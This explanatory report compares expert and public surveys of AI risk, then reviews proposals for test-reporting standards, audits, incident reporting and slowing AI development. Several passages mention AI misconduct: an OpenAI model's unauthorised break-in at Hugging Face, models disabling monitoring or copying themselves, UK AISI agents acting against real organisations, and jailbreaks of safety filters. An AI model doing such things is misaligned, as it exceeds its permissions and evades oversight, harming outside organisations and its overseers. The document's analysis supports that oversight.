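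### The odds of extinction, and two kinds of average

Surveys of AI researchers supply most of the figures that people quote about extinction, and the best-known ones are now history. They come from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys*, a list from a group campaigning to pause AI development, gives the 2022 result for "really bad outcomes (such as human extinction)" as a mean of 14% and a median of 5%. Here is how ten invented researchers could produce exactly those figures:

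1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40%, 58%

The ten answers add up to 140, so the mean is 14%. The median, midway between the two middle answers, is 5%. Six of the ten researchers put the risk at 5% or less, so a newspaper could fairly report that most researchers think disaster very unlikely, while another could report that researchers on average see a one-in-seven chance of it. If the most worried researcher went from 58% to 98%, the mean would rise to 18% and the median would stay at 5%.

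The median describes a typical researcher's view and is unaffected by how frightened the most frightened researchers are. The mean gives every answer the same weight, which is sensible if any of the ten might be right, but a few extreme answers can dominate it. The studies above differ partly because the forecasting panel reported medians and the Delphi study reported means.

The mean estimate in the 2023 survey also varied from 14% to 19.4%, depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question. Respondents chose whether to take part, and people who build AI systems have no special training in estimating the risk of extinction.

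Specialists in AI safety gave higher figures. In an older survey on PauseAI's list, safety researchers' median estimate was a 30% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems failing to do what their deployers intended. Individual estimates ranged from about 1% to about 99%, so there is no single expert view to compare with the public's.

The same list includes a poll in which the British public put the chance of human extinction from AI at 9%. That is higher than the 2022 researchers' median of 5% but lower than their mean of 14%. It is unclear whether the 9% is a mean or a median, and the two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison does not settle whether the public was more worried than the experts.

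### Why a probability is not a worry

The estimates cover such different outcomes that they hardly belong on one scale.

| Experts | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 survey | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities alone | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
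| Panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years because of AI | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2022 | "Really bad outcomes", such as extinction | None | 5% (median), 14% (mean) |

Comparing any of these with a poll of the public is even harder. The 87% of Americans who told Verasight they were concerned about AI and biological or chemical weapons did not necessarily think an attack was likely. Two people could both put the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic in the next decade at 2% and still give a pollster opposite answers. A nurse who worked through the last pandemic might say she is "very concerned", while a man who thinks 2% is low and has a sick parent to worry about might say he is "not at all concerned".

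Conversely, a researcher could put the risk of catastrophe this century at 10%, expect AI to cure several cancers in the meantime, and tell Pew that she is more excited than concerned. A pollster would count her among the optimists, even though her estimate is twice the 2022 median among researchers. Concern depends on how bad the outcome would be, how soon it might come, whether it would affect the person answering, and what else is on their mind.

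Pew found the public more concerned than experts about AI reducing human connection, by 57% to 37%. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, similar shares of experts (68.4%) and the public (66.7%) expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Although the samples differ, the results suggest that the two groups expect similar effects on relationships, but the public worries about them more.

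A fair comparison requires asking the public and the experts the same question. Pew asked both groups about concern and the forecasting panel asked both about probability, but none of these surveys asked both groups how concerned they were about catastrophe.

### Whose forecasts have held up?

Experts have predicted AI progress better than the public, but not especially well, so their record is only a limited reason to trust them when the two disagree. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

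In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the forecasting panel's experts predicted the length of the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open and almost eight months of the year left, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 18 minutes short of that median.

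People who forecast AI progress accurately may still be wrong about its dangers. The best test so far is a tournament on existential risk that began in 2022 with 169 participants, which Hadshar describes in an account written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Saeri and colleagues write that the tournament put the probability of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-term questions settled by mid-2025. Their accuracy so far therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's long-range forecasts.

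Beliefs about the pace of progress also affect estimates of danger, and experts disagree widely about that pace. The forecasting panel's median expert expected general AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower milestone and should come first, but that explains only part of the gap of more than twenty years. Someone who accepts the 2027 forecast would give much more weight to the "rapid" row of the panel's catastrophe table.

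### Why the groups differ

The public's lack of knowledge about AI may explain some of its worry, but it can't be the whole explanation. Many people misunderstand how chatbots work, and a third of the public told Pew they weren't sure whether AI would benefit or harm them, compared with 9% of experts. Yet the public is more concerned than experts about jobs and equally concerned about bias, which would be odd if ignorance were the only cause. Knowledge doesn't always reassure people, either. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers' job prospects, apparently because they had more faith in self-driving vehicles.

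Self-interest is another possible explanation, since many experts earn their living from AI. Experts at companies trusted companies more than experts at universities did, but this may be because people who trust companies are more willing to work for them. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. They found that 31% of practitioners but only 4% of the public favoured training AI on copyrighted work without consent. They suggest practitioners may be more favourable because easier access to data could help their careers. The exact percentages are unreliable, since the survey recruited people through e-mail lists, social media and Reddit.

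The superforecasters' answers give some reason to doubt this explanation. They qualified for the panel through forecasting contests, so most of them presumably have much less at stake in AI than people who work in the field. Yet 69.8% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, a higher share than among the experts. Self-interest can also make people more pessimistic, because a safety researcher's funding may depend on other people taking the danger seriously.

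People also choose their field. Someone who thinks AI is mostly harmful is unlikely to spend a career improving it, and someone who fears a catastrophe may go into safety research. Conference authors would therefore be more optimistic than safety researchers even if neither group had learned anything from its work.

The shortage of women in the field explains only a small part of the gap between experts and the public. Pew's percentages for men, women and all experts imply that about three-quarters of its experts were men, and men are more optimistic about AI than women among both experts and the public. If half the experts had been women, the share expecting a positive effect from AI would have been about 50% instead of 56%, compared with 17% of the public.

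Exposure to harm probably matters too. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic found that the most common fears were job loss (64%) and becoming mentally dependent on AI (56%). A well-paid engineer who understands the technology has less to fear from either than a call-centre worker does. But the published comparisons don't break down the public's answers by how easily AI could do each person's job, so they can't show how much exposure contributes.

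Differences in distrust of companies and government cannot alone explain the 36-point gap in overall concern between the public and experts. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, and 62% and 53% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it. Distrust could still matter more to people who depend on those institutions for protection, such as a worker who would need government help after losing a job to AI.

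The surveys therefore suggest that neither ignorance, self-interest nor distrust fully explains the gap, but they can't show whether experts' views come from what they have learned or from the kind of people who become experts. Both would produce the same percentages in a one-time survey. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask students the same questions before they chose a field and again after they had worked in it for several years.

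## What could developers, regulators and researchers do about inconsistency?

Developers could make their test results much easier to compare by publishing details they already have. Getting reluctant companies to run the tests, or to act on a bad result, would probably take laws and inspectors who can see confidential evidence. Detailed proposals exist for most of this, but few governments or companies have tried them. There is little evidence so far that published scorecards change what developers do.

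### A common way to report tests

Two developers can give their models the same test and describe it so differently that nobody can compare the scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. With the help of a three-page template, developers would explain in the system card which danger the test is relevant to, how testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and human experts scored, and what the company concluded. Outsiders could then award a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

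*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025. For each company's best-reported test, OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19. But 16 of the 23 criteria were met somewhere by at least one company, so each could have improved by copying the others. None of the companies gave an example question or a full account of elicitation, or said what result would have changed its conclusion.

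One of OpenAI's results shows why the details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find what went wrong in laboratory work. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single right answer. When SecureBio ran a harder version, in which the model has to pick every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's scores would conclude that o3 was no better at virology than o1. The table reworks OpenAI's result along the lines of the standard.

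| Detail | OpenAI's report | A fuller report |
|---|---|---|
| Format | One right answer per question | Explains that SecureBio recommends a harder version |
| Scores | o3 59%, o1 59% | Adds the harder version: o3 44%, o1 35% |
| Uncertainty | No margin of error | About 5 points either way, if the test had 350 questions like the one OpenAI later used for GPT-5.5 |
| Example | None | One question, with dangerous details removed |
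| What would change the conclusion | Not stated | A score, set in advance, that would lead to a higher risk rating |

SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have filled in all of the last column at the time. The easier version may have hidden the improvement because both models had reached its ceiling. Guessing is also more likely to succeed on the easier version. With five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time if there is one right answer, but only about 3% if any combination could be right.

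STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could earn full marks by carefully describing a useless test. The first version also leaves out uplift trials and cyberattacks. McCaslin and colleagues point to medicine, where a reporting standard for clinical trials has helped. But a medical journal can reject a paper that omits the required details, while nobody can reject a system card because the company publishes it itself.

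Some details could also help an attacker. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold these if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* would keep more private. Companies would publish their main findings and public benchmark results, share detailed methods only within trusted networks, and keep specific vulnerabilities to themselves. That may be sensible for security, but most outside readers still couldn't judge the elicitation.

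### What to disclose about internal use

California and the EU require some information about how developers use their own models, but neither specifies what companies must include. Charnock and colleagues suggest questions in four areas: what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. A company would report, for example, whether its models work unsupervised for minutes or for days, what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to get a model to evade monitoring.

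The company would publish a summary and give sensitive details to auditors or regulators in confidence. It would also report scores on a few tests of AI research ability with every major internal model or every 90 days, whichever came first. Similar confidential access has already let British and American government testers find universal jailbreaks in non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. There is no comparable evidence that regular public summaries make internal use safer.

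Disclosure could even backfire, because a company that learns that a rival has moved most of its computing to automated research may hurry to do the same. To reduce this risk, Charnock and colleagues propose giving the most sensitive figures only to regulators and trusted outsiders. A quarterly report would also come too late to stop an incident like the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, although a regulator who already knew how much freedom OpenAI gave its models might have asked about it sooner.

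### A list of every change

Companies often revise their safety frameworks without announcing every material change, and California's law requires them only to justify a revision. Zhu proposes also requiring them to list every changed commitment. A company could number its commitments, use software to mark the differences between the old and new texts, and have someone record whether each commitment became stronger, became weaker or moved to another document. It would also keep every old version online at a separate web address. In the revisions Zhu studied, companies that mentioned more separate items in their account of the changes left fewer changes unannounced. Whether the account was a list or continuous prose made no clear difference.

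A company that lists the changes to its framework might bury an important one among fifty trivial ones, or write a vaguer framework so that it has less to list. A regulator could address the burying by requiring weakened promises to come at the top. Vagueness is harder to prevent, but readers can at least see that a framework is vague. Listing changes probably takes the least work of all the proposals, and companies have no obvious security reason to refuse, since both versions are already public.

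### Sharing methods between rivals

The Frontier Model Forum lets its members warn each other about dangers and work on standard methods for measuring capabilities. If one company finds that a popular biology test is misleading, the others can stop relying on it. The Forum also suggests that a common approach could help settle whether companies should measure risk against a fixed baseline or against what rivals have already released.

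Sharing testing methods would most help the developers that test least, but most of these are outside the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum lists frameworks from six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and the Chinese developers would benefit only if the members published their methods. An industry body may also settle on a standard weak enough for its least careful member to accept.

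Antitrust law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. According to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026), Congress had already drafted an antitrust bill the companies wanted, but the bill heading for a House vote in September was about who pays for electricity infrastructure.

### Independent audits

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to say how much confidence their findings deserve. Auditors need more access for audits meant to give more confidence.

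| Level | Access | What the audit can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word | Risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions left unchecked | The full range of systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
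| AAL-4 | Enough to expose serious deception | That the company has not misled the auditors in any important way | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level, auditors might examine the model's internal workings, training records and the allocation of computing power, and interview staff. A few auditors could read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company could correct factual errors in the draft but not change the conclusions. Its board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a shorter one. Findings would lapse when something they depended on changed, such as the model.

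Audits can be less reliable when a company picks its own auditor, because it may quietly hire several and publish only the most favourable report. If each auditor has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, a company that hires one has a 30% chance of getting a clean report it doesn't deserve. If it hires three, the chance rises to about 66%. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose standard contracts that prevent such selective publication, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing firms and AI companies. They also want a supervisor for the auditors, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American listed companies, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

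Such audits would address outsiders' heavy dependence on what companies choose to show them. The evidence for audits comes mostly from other industries, along with a few reviews such as METR's work at Anthropic. There may be too few qualified auditors, and a rush to train more could produce firms that only check paperwork. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but they will only check whether a company followed its own standards.

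A company can ignore even a good auditor. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared METR's monitoring of the company to bank supervision. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. A government could apply some of that pressure without a new penalty if it bought AI only from audited companies, as Brundage and colleagues also recommend.

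### Reporting incidents before anyone is hurt

California's law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in because a loss of control counts as an incident only if it hurts someone. If, hypothetically, one in a hundred serious losses of control injured someone, the state would hear about only that one, even though the other 99 might have the same cause.

A better rule would base reporting on what the model did. A company would have to report within days if a model got into an outside system without permission, disabled its monitoring or copied itself elsewhere. The regulator could warn other developers in confidence, then publish the lessons once companies had fixed the flaw. Brundage and colleagues propose that a serious incident should also trigger a new audit.

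The main danger of an incident-reporting rule is that it would penalize good monitoring, because a developer that monitors carefully will find more incidents than a careless one and could appear less safe. Regulators could reduce this effect by being lenient with developers that report promptly and punishing concealment severely. They would also need enough staff to find the important reports among the trivial ones.

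### Proposals to slow development

Some people who build the models want governments to go further. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The letter addresses the fear that any company or country that slows down alone will fall behind. The signatories have inside knowledge of the industry, but the letter does not bind their employers.

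In September their argument gained a powerful supporter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The leading developers then signed a voluntary accord at the White House. At the end of November Amodei outlined a possible law with five parts, which VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, summarise. Developers would have to:

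- assess the risks of their models
- accept outside testing and audits
- give independent evaluators a permanent place inside the company
- wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one
- accept that the government could block training or a release

The waiting period is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can check it. If each model could help build its successor only after 90 days, there could be at most about four such steps a year, even if training took no time. A 60-day wait would allow six. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already observes a 14-day wait, which would allow 26.

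A wait would also give testers more time. Some outside testers of the flagship models in the July index had three weeks or less. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. But a law would have to define what counts as a new model, or a company could describe each successor as a small update and never wait.

Companies can now ignore or rewrite their own safety frameworks, and a power to block training would address that problem. It is also the hardest part to use well, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Officials would have to rely on forecasts, results from earlier models and the company's security. They could also misuse the power. When the US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June, it did not publish the order, so outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified the decision.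 A law could limit the risk of misuse by requiring officials to give written reasons and letting companies appeal quickly to a court with access to the technical evidence.

Amodei also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks even Anthropic's current standards are badly inadequate. If he is right, a law that brought every developer up to Anthropic's level would make practice more consistent without making it safe.

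### Would the rules protect the companies that wrote them?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

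Compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year (an invented figure), a company with revenue of $10 million would spend half its revenue on it, while a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05%. A law can avoid this by exempting small companies, as the state laws largely do. Advocates of stricter rules reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download and modify them. An exemption based on revenue would exempt small companies even if their models were dangerous, while one based on what a model can do would require small companies to test their models.

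In October, Sacks also objected to the threshold in a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier AI. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. If a training run of that size costs $40 million today, it would cost $10 million after the price of computing halved twice. A regulator could raise the threshold every year or combine it with tests of what a model can do.

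Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of Anthropic because he fears rules that are too light for it, whereas Sacks fears rules that are too heavy for everyone else. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company's motives are a reason to have someone else write the details of its proposal, though they don't determine whether the proposal is good.

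Sacks and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, have said that companies worried about safety can slow down on their own. Saunders reports that Johnson called this a corporate responsibility. But Amodei argues that only a law can make everyone comply.

PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the executives' September appeals had run into political intransigence in Washington. By early December, Congress had passed no law in response. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January, which may make a law more likely.

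### Tests that allow comparison

Researchers can do much without waiting for Congress. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects published test scores and shows what each one measured. For instance, a reported GPT-5 score of 99.4% on a mathematics test called MATH is actually its accuracy on the advanced part of a smaller set, MATH-500. The system also flags missing settings, shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and warns when two reports disagree. Such a record might have prevented the confusion over whether Claude Opus 4.7's 96% on Cybench was measured with one attempt or ten.

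Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. The true rate of disagreement could be lower, because people may be more likely to repeat tests they doubt, but it is high enough to make a single unconfirmed score a weak basis for a safety decision.

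The cards can organise only published information, so they would have nothing on Mistral Large 3 and biological weapons. To fill such gaps, an independent body could keep a private set of questions and run it on every developer's model, with the same tools, time and number of attempts. It would test each closed model with its safeguards on and off. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, has published step-by-step guidance on running automated tests and eliciting a model's abilities, which would help different testers work consistently.

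Testing every model under the same conditions can still be unfair, because tools that suit one model may hold back another. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, did worse on cyber tests with extra computing time than without it. Each developer could therefore also submit its own best result, with a full description of how it got it. These results would give a better idea of the most each model can do, while the common test would still allow comparisons between models.

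Outside testers need standards as well. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, advises them to state what a test is for and to document the method and data. SecureBio follows its own rules and AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators. It publishes some of its reports separately from the developer's.

### Protection for outside investigators

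Someone who tests a closed model without the company's permission may break its terms of use, and could lose access or be sued. A company could use those terms to keep critics out. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who investigate in good faith and follow accepted practice.

An investigator might register a plan, avoid other people's data, report any dangerous flaw to the company first and wait a fixed period before publishing. In return, the company could not sue the investigator or close their account. This arrangement would help most at companies that allow little external testing, and it would cost taxpayers almost nothing.

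A criminal caught attacking a model could claim to be a researcher, though registering in advance would make that harder. Careful testers can also do damage by accident, as the UK's AISI found when its AI agents acted against real organisations during a routine test. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only those who follow the agreed practices, and warn against leaving victims with nobody to hold responsible.

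### Surveys that measure knowledge

Most polls about AI measure how worried people are, but not whether they understand what they are worried about. A better survey would first ask people to name dangers in their own words, then test their knowledge, and finally ask how concerned they are and what they would give up for more safety. Asking experts the same questions would allow a direct comparison with the public.

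One quiz question is not enough to distinguish people who know the answer from people who guess it. If everyone who didn't know the answer to the Searchlight survey's four-option chatbot question had guessed at random, only about 4% of people would have known it, and another 24% would have guessed correctly. Researchers could get a much more reliable measure by asking five such questions, because fewer than 2% of people guessing at random would get four or more right.

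The survey would also have to be large. If 280 out of 1,000 people passed the quiz, chance alone could produce a gap of about seven points in concern between those who passed and those who failed. Even a larger gap would not show that knowledge had changed anyone's mind, since people who already worry about AI may read more about it. Researchers could test whether knowledge changes concern by giving a random half of the sample a short explanation and asking everyone again some months later.

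### Getting findings to people who can use them

Few people will read a system card, so a one-page summary of each model would be more useful. For each danger, it could show whether anyone tested for it, who ran the test, whether they ran it before release, and whether the version tested was the one released to the public. It would also mark dangers for which no test was reported, so that readers could see these as easily as bad results.

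Letter grades are even simpler, but rounding can make a trivial change look important. Evaluation Cards present the same evidence in separate views for researchers and people who work on policy. A short summary probably has the most effect when read by business customers, government buyers, insurers and journalists, who can pressure a company in a way that a single chatbot user cannot.

Job applicants may also influence developers' safety practices. Amodei writes that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in those practices. This is a founder's account of his own company's success, and Mowshowitz suspects that some applicants name a safety practice because they want to fit in. But leading developers compete hard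 for a small number of researchers, so it is plausible that they pay attention to why researchers turn them down.

### Have scorecards changed anything?

There is little evidence that grading developers on safety changes what they do. Meta answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in July, after skipping the previous one, and published a fuller safety framework, but legal deadlines may have mattered more than its grade from the institute. xAI stopped answering the survey.

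There is better evidence that scorecards can get companies to disclose information. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies' replies to their first scores raised the average by almost ten points. But supplying facts on request is different from running a new test, and it is unclear whether the effect lasted. Zhu notes that the index found transparency declining after an early improvement, although its criteria also changed.

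Researchers could run a fairer test by measuring twenty practices at every company but publishing the scores for only ten, chosen at random. If companies improved more on the published ten, the publicity probably had an effect. The result would be rough with only nine companies, and the researchers would have to keep the scores for the other ten practices secret for about a year. It would still be much better evidence of the effect of publicity than a rising grade alone.

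### Box-ticking, immature tests and developers out of reach

Any standard that matters gives companies a reason to satisfy its wording without fulfilling its purpose. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking for specific facts, such as whether somebody independent had checked the answer key, because companies can easily answer a vague question with a vague paragraph. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures, so that a company cannot prepare for a known list. The two approaches conflict, since results are easiest to compare when everyone uses the same measures. A fixed core of tests with some unannounced additions would be a reasonable compromise.

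A legal standard could also remain in force after the science behind it goes out of date, as the old hacking puzzles did. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by requiring a developer to test for a danger and explain its method, while leaving the choice of test to a technical body that reviews it every year. Reporting rules stay useful longer than test scores, because readers will always need to know which model was tested, how hard the testers tried and what result would have worried them.

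No country can regulate every developer. The EU can restrict a foreign company's access to its market, and public agencies can refuse to buy models that nobody has tested. China and the United States have taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents. Amodei welcomes this and wants the two countries to coordinate on safety while the United States keeps its limits on chip exports. But none of these measures can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so open-weight models have to be tested before release.
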